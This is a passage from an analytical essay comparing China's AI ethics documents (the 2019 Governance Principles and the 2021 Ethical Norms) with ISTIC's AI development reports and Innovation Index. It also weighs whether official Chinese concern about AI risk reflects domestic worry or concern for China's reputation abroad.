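The Innovation Index scores countries on five dimensions, none of which is safety. The science ministry's main statements on AI ethics come from a separate body, the National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee (国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会), which the office in charge of the 2017 Plan set up in early 2019. The committee has issued two general documents, the Governance Principles for New Generation AI (the 2019 Principles) and the Ethical Norms for New Generation AI (the 2021 Norms). ISTIC produced neither, but they show what the same ministry's experts thought responsible AI required.

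### The 2019 Principles

The committee issued the 2019 Principles, a set of eight, on 17 June 2019 under the subtitle "developing responsible AI" (发展负责任的人工智能), after collecting suggestions online and consulting experts.

| Principle | What the committee asked for |
|---|---|
| Harmony and friendliness (和谐友好) | AI that serves human welfare and respects people's rights and interests; no abuse or malicious use |
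| Fairness and justice (公平公正) | No bias or discrimination in data, algorithms or products |
| Inclusion and sharing (包容共享) | Help for vulnerable groups to adapt; a narrower digital divide; no data or platform monopolies |
| Respect for privacy (尊重隐私) | Boundaries on the use of personal information; a way for people to withdraw their consent |
| Safety and controllability (安全可控) | More transparent, explainable and reliable systems; the ability to assess and control their safety |
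| Shared responsibility (共担责任) | Clear duties for developers and users; warnings to people about risks |
| Open collaboration (开放协作) | An international governance framework that respects each country's own principles and practices |
| Agile governance (敏捷治理) | Prompt action on risks while innovation continues; research on the risks of more advanced AI |

The word 安全 in the fifth principle means both "safety" and "security", so it can cover a model that behaves dangerously and one that a hacker can break into.

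The English version on the website of the Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences differs from the Chinese in several places. It has "respecting human rights" where the Chinese has 尊重人类权益, "respecting human rights and interests", a looser phrase than the standard term for human rights, 人权. It also adds a reference to the UN's sustainable development goals. Both changes would appeal to foreign readers. But the English weakens the call for developers to eliminate bias by adding "as much as possible", and it omits the call for international standards alongside the governance framework.

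### What the 2021 Norms added

The same committee issued the 2021 Norms on 25 September, partly to refine and carry out the 2019 Principles. The Norms have 25 articles, with six basic requirements for everyone and 18 specific ones for people who manage, develop, supply or use AI.

The largest addition in the 2021 Norms concerns human control. The 2019 Principles called for controllable systems but did not specify who had the right to control them. Under Article 3 of the Norms, people may refuse an AI service, and may leave an interaction with AI or halt a system at any time, so that AI is "always under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下). Humans also bear final responsibility, so a company could not blame its model for a harmful decision.

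Suppliers must tell users when a product contains AI and label its functions and limits. They must also prepare for emergencies and plan how to compensate people for losses. Article 7 bans officials from misusing their power in ways that infringe people's rights, including privacy, freedom, dignity and safety.

The committee did not repeat its 2019 call for research on more advanced AI. Under Article 8, managers should carry out general risk monitoring and early warning, and under Article 3, everyone should neither underestimate nor exaggerate ethical risks (不低估不夸大). MOST vice-minister Li Meng had already told a Beijing conference in October 2019 that "strong AI", meaning systems with broad human-like abilities, was still rather distant, according to Huanqiu's *2019北京智源大会在京开幕 中外学术大咖共话人工智能研究前沿* (2019). Li thought people should avoid the fear that came from expecting it soon.

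Neither document is a law. The 2021 Norms took effect on publication and use strict words such as "prohibit", but they contain no penalties. Companies, universities and government departments "may" (可) draw up more detailed rules based on them.

Liu Xiaoxiao and Yang Guoliang (2026), in *中国人工智能治理政策的结构特征与优化路径*, examined 42 Chinese policy texts on AI, data and computing from January 2017 to April 2024. They classed 22 as laws or regulations and only five as principles or initiatives, which they describe as soft guidance. They put the 2021 Norms and five other texts in a third group, standards and norms. In their view, China relies too heavily on binding law, which could discourage innovation, and too little on soft guidance.

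Other laws and rules make some of what the committee asked for compulsory. China's Personal Information Protection Law took effect in November 2021, rules on recommendation algorithms followed in March 2022, and seven departments issued measures on generative AI in July 2023. A company that collects personal data unlawfully is liable under the Personal Information Protection Law, whether or not it accepts the 2021 Norms.

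### The reports from 2019 to 2024

The first Development Report came out 24 days before the 2019 Principles, so its compilers were not applying them. The findings Xing reported were about papers, patents, companies, national strategies and education. Xinhua's short story on the October 2020 edition is similar, although the Principles were 16 months old by then. Neither account mentions a finding on safety or ethics, but reporters at a launch tend to pick rankings and growth rates, so they could easily have left out a chapter on governance.

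Zhao's clearest statement on international governance came with the Model Map in May 2023. China Daily published it in Chinese and English, with a different sentence structure in each language.

In the Chinese text, Zhao says China needs to coordinate its resources and research forces better, speed up basic research and innovation, and "actively participate in global AI governance" (积极参与全球人工智能治理). All three are meant to promote the "orderly development" (有序发展) of large models. In the English version, China coordinates resources and speeds up research "so as to" take part in governance, which then promotes orderly development. This makes taking part in global governance the reason for the research, a priority it doesn't have in the Chinese text, which is safer to rely on.

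Zhao returned to the subject in July 2024, when she said the Innovation Index was meant to cover governance, among other things. She also wanted the index to make China's position clear, a diplomatic aim that is unusual for a statistical ranking. Coverage of the launch does not include the index's method for measuring governance.

### Governance as a condition of development

In her 2023 sentence, Zhao treated governance as something large models need to develop well, but she did not explain how it would help. Clear rules could make companies and the public more willing to use AI, and helping to write international rules could let China stop other countries from shutting out its companies. Either way, governance and faster research serve the same end, and Zhao saw no conflict between them.

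A limit on development would require developers to delay or abandon a model that proved too dangerous, even if this put China further behind. Zhao did not say at what point they should do this.

Other Chinese bodies have expressed the same idea. The eighth of the 2019 Principles also uses the phrase 有序发展 and calls for dealing with risks while innovation continues. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), argues that the industry can develop sustainably only with a "safety core" (安全内核) inside its "development flywheel" (发展飞轮). The academy is more explicit than Zhao in making safety a condition of growth.

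This reading is tentative because it rests on one sentence by Zhao, in a newspaper report of a speech about large models. "Orderly" can imply restraint, since a government that wants orderly growth may block growth it considers disorderly. Zhao's Chinese sentence also lists governance alongside two other tasks and does not say that development would fail without it, so "condition" is a little stronger than her words. The 2021 Norms also set limits. Article 10 tells developers not to carry out research that violates ethics, and Article 15 bars companies from selling AI products that fall below quality standards. If Zhao elsewhere supported holding back a model until it passed a safety test, or put safety ahead of catching up with the United States, the reading would be wrong.

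### The 2026 Innovation Index and China's official position

By July 2026, the Innovation Index listed governance as one of four world trends. In Yicai's copy of the Xinhua story, the trend reads "全球人工智能治理面临紧迫需求，中国多维度推动全球治理与普惠合作" (global AI governance is urgently needed, and China is promoting it, along with inclusive cooperation, in several ways). Huang Qi presented the report. Press accounts do not mention Zhao, so the statement is ISTIC's and not evidence of her own views.

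Liu Yin attributes it to the rapid advance of frontier models, which has increased concern that their risks will spill over (风险外溢), and to an 89% rise in AI-driven cyberattacks in 2025. The cyberattacks are the most specific danger mentioned in coverage of ISTIC's AI reports. Liu does not explain who counted them or what made one "AI-driven". Better detection or a broader definition could account for part of the increase.

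The evidence of China's contribution is also inconclusive. Over the previous three years, China led or took part in drafting more than a quarter of international AI standards. Taking part can mean chairing a committee or sending it one expert, so the figure is better evidence of China's involvement than of its leadership. ISTIC also found that developing countries were closing the gap with rich ones in the number of large models and advanced AI degree courses. It linked this to a UN resolution on AI capacity-building and a Chinese plan with the same purpose. Cheaper computing and freely available models could have narrowed the gap without the resolution or the plan.

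ISTIC's wording closely follows the government's. China issued a Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025 and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, meant especially to give developing countries a larger role. A year later, countries signed the agreement to found it, with headquarters in Shanghai. In the Fudan University report *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, Yao Xu and colleagues (2026) write that China has stressed advancing development and security together. They think global governance as a whole is moving towards equal emphasis on the two, with the United Nations increasingly the main channel. They want clear red lines on security, and write that Western governments have put less emphasis on AI safety since 2025. Coverage of the Innovation Index describes no proposal as strong as red lines.

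The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *China-U.S. AI Dialogue Takes Another Step Forward* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping proposed at the White House in September 2026 that China and the United States discuss AI's risks and benefits and guard together against its misuse.

### Which risks the reports mention

The table compares the full texts of the committee's two documents with press accounts of ISTIC's reports. In the last column, "not mentioned" means only that the press accounts do not mention the topic.

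| Subject | 2019 Principles | 2021 Norms | Press accounts of ISTIC's reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Boundaries and consent | Informed consent; no unlawful collection | Not mentioned |
| Bias | Eliminate it | Review data and algorithms for it | Not mentioned |
| Misuse | Ban abuse and illegal use | Ban illegal use and threats to national or public security | AI-driven cyberattacks (2026) |
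| Human control | Controllable systems | Rights to refuse, leave and halt AI | Not mentioned |
| Jobs | Help vulnerable groups adapt; job losses absent | Alternatives for vulnerable groups; job losses absent | Losses not mentioned |
| More advanced AI | Study its risks | Only general risk monitoring | Risks from frontier models (2026) |
| International cooperation | A framework with broad consensus | Much the same | Zhao's remarks (2023); China's contributions (2026) |

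Neither committee document mentions job losses or weapons. The omission of job losses is surprising, since automation was already a common worry in 2019. The committee came closest to addressing them when it asked for education and for help for people who might struggle to adapt.

The committee was writing rules of conduct, so it had to consider how a developer or an official might harm someone. ISTIC was comparing countries, and the danger it raised most often at its launches was that China would stay behind the United States. Both concerns are legitimate, but a country can score well on papers, chips and investment even if its companies ignore all eight principles.

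MOST, the ministry above ISTIC, has gone further than the reports. According to the China Development Research Foundation's account of a March 2024 forum, MOST vice-minister Wu Zhaohui said in a speech that large models had opened the way to general AI. Wu warned of privacy leaks, convincing falsehoods that weaken public trust, and people becoming emotionally dependent on AI products, and also warned that AI might surpass humans in some fields and threaten humanity's common interests. In 2019, by contrast, Li Meng had viewed strong AI as still distant. The arrival of ChatGPT between the two statements probably explains much of the change.

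### "People-centred" AI

The phrase 以人为本, translated as "people-centred", "human-centred" or "people-oriented", is common in Chinese statements on AI. The coverage does not attribute it to Zhao or to an ISTIC report, and the 2019 Principles do not contain it. The committee used it in Article 3 of the 2021 Norms, as did Wu in 2024 and Xi at the opening of the conference where ISTIC launched the 2026 Innovation Index. It is the state's phrase, so its appearance in an article about Zhao does not mean that she said it.

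It commits nobody to much by itself. In the 2021 Norms it comes just before instructions to respect human rights (here the committee did write 人权), follow the ethics of the country or region, and put the public interest first. A person who objects to a surveillance camera and an official who says the camera protects the public could both appeal to that article. The right to halt an AI system is much more specific.

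Chinese writers also apply the phrase outside China, as when Liu and Yang use 以人为本 to describe the European Union's approach to AI. But Global Times, a state-owned newspaper, used "people-centered AI" in June 2023 to contrast China with other countries. Zhu and Chen (2022), in *Building “AI for Good” Community with Shared Future*, connect the principle with China's role as "a responsible power". Asia News Network's *AI for good* (2023), reprinted from China Daily, puts a "people-centered vision" at the front of the global governance initiative that China proposed that year.

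More recently, the phrase has also appeared alongside technical guidance. Jiang and Shi (2026), in *China promotes human-centered AI governance*, report that a national cybersecurity standards committee issued ethics and safety guidelines for AI applications in May 2026 that emphasize human leadership over AI systems. Such guidelines could give the phrase practical meaning if they specify what developers should build or test.

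### Concern at home and reputation abroad

Some evidence suggests that Chinese officials take these risks seriously for their own reasons. Most of the texts that Liu and Yang studied are binding laws, regulations or government plans, and a government interested only in its image would not need so many. Wu Wenjun, Huang Tiejun and Gong Ke found in *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China* (2020) that Chinese institutions had also started research projects on the technology of governing AI. Wu Zhaohui's worry about emotional dependence is about products that Chinese companies sell to Chinese users, and raising it does little for China's reputation abroad.

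Other evidence suggests a concern with reputation. Beijing Review (2023), a state magazine for foreign readers, said China was "setting a precedent" for other nations and gave the 2021 Norms as an example. On the day ISTIC launched the 2026 Innovation Index, a centre at Fudan released a separate index of AI governance, which also ranked China second to the United States, according to *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026). Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, which an Australian news agency carried, supports both views. It promotes China's record to readers abroad, but that record includes State Council guidelines that call for risk monitoring, early warning and emergency response at home.

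*Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, by MERICS, a Berlin research institute that studies China, advises European policymakers to treat the Chinese government's statements on AI ethics "with great caution" and to push back against China's use and export of AI for surveillance. The view that the government's concern about ethics is real is hard to defend on surveillance, because the government would have to restrain itself. Article 7 of the 2021 Norms tells officials not to misuse their power, but it names no one to investigate complaints, and the expert committee that wrote it has no authority over the police.

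The two motives can easily coexist. An official worried about AI fraud may also want foreign governments to admire China's rules against it. Evidence of real concern is strongest for harms that companies cause, where China has passed binding laws, and much weaker for the state's own use of AI.

Concern for China's reputation explains what the press has reported so far of ISTIC's reports better than concern about safety does. The 2026 Innovation Index mentions the urgent need for governance in the same sentence as China's efforts to meet it, and the supporting figures mostly describe China's contributions. An indicator for safety testing or reported AI incidents would be better evidence of concern about safety, because China could lose points on it.
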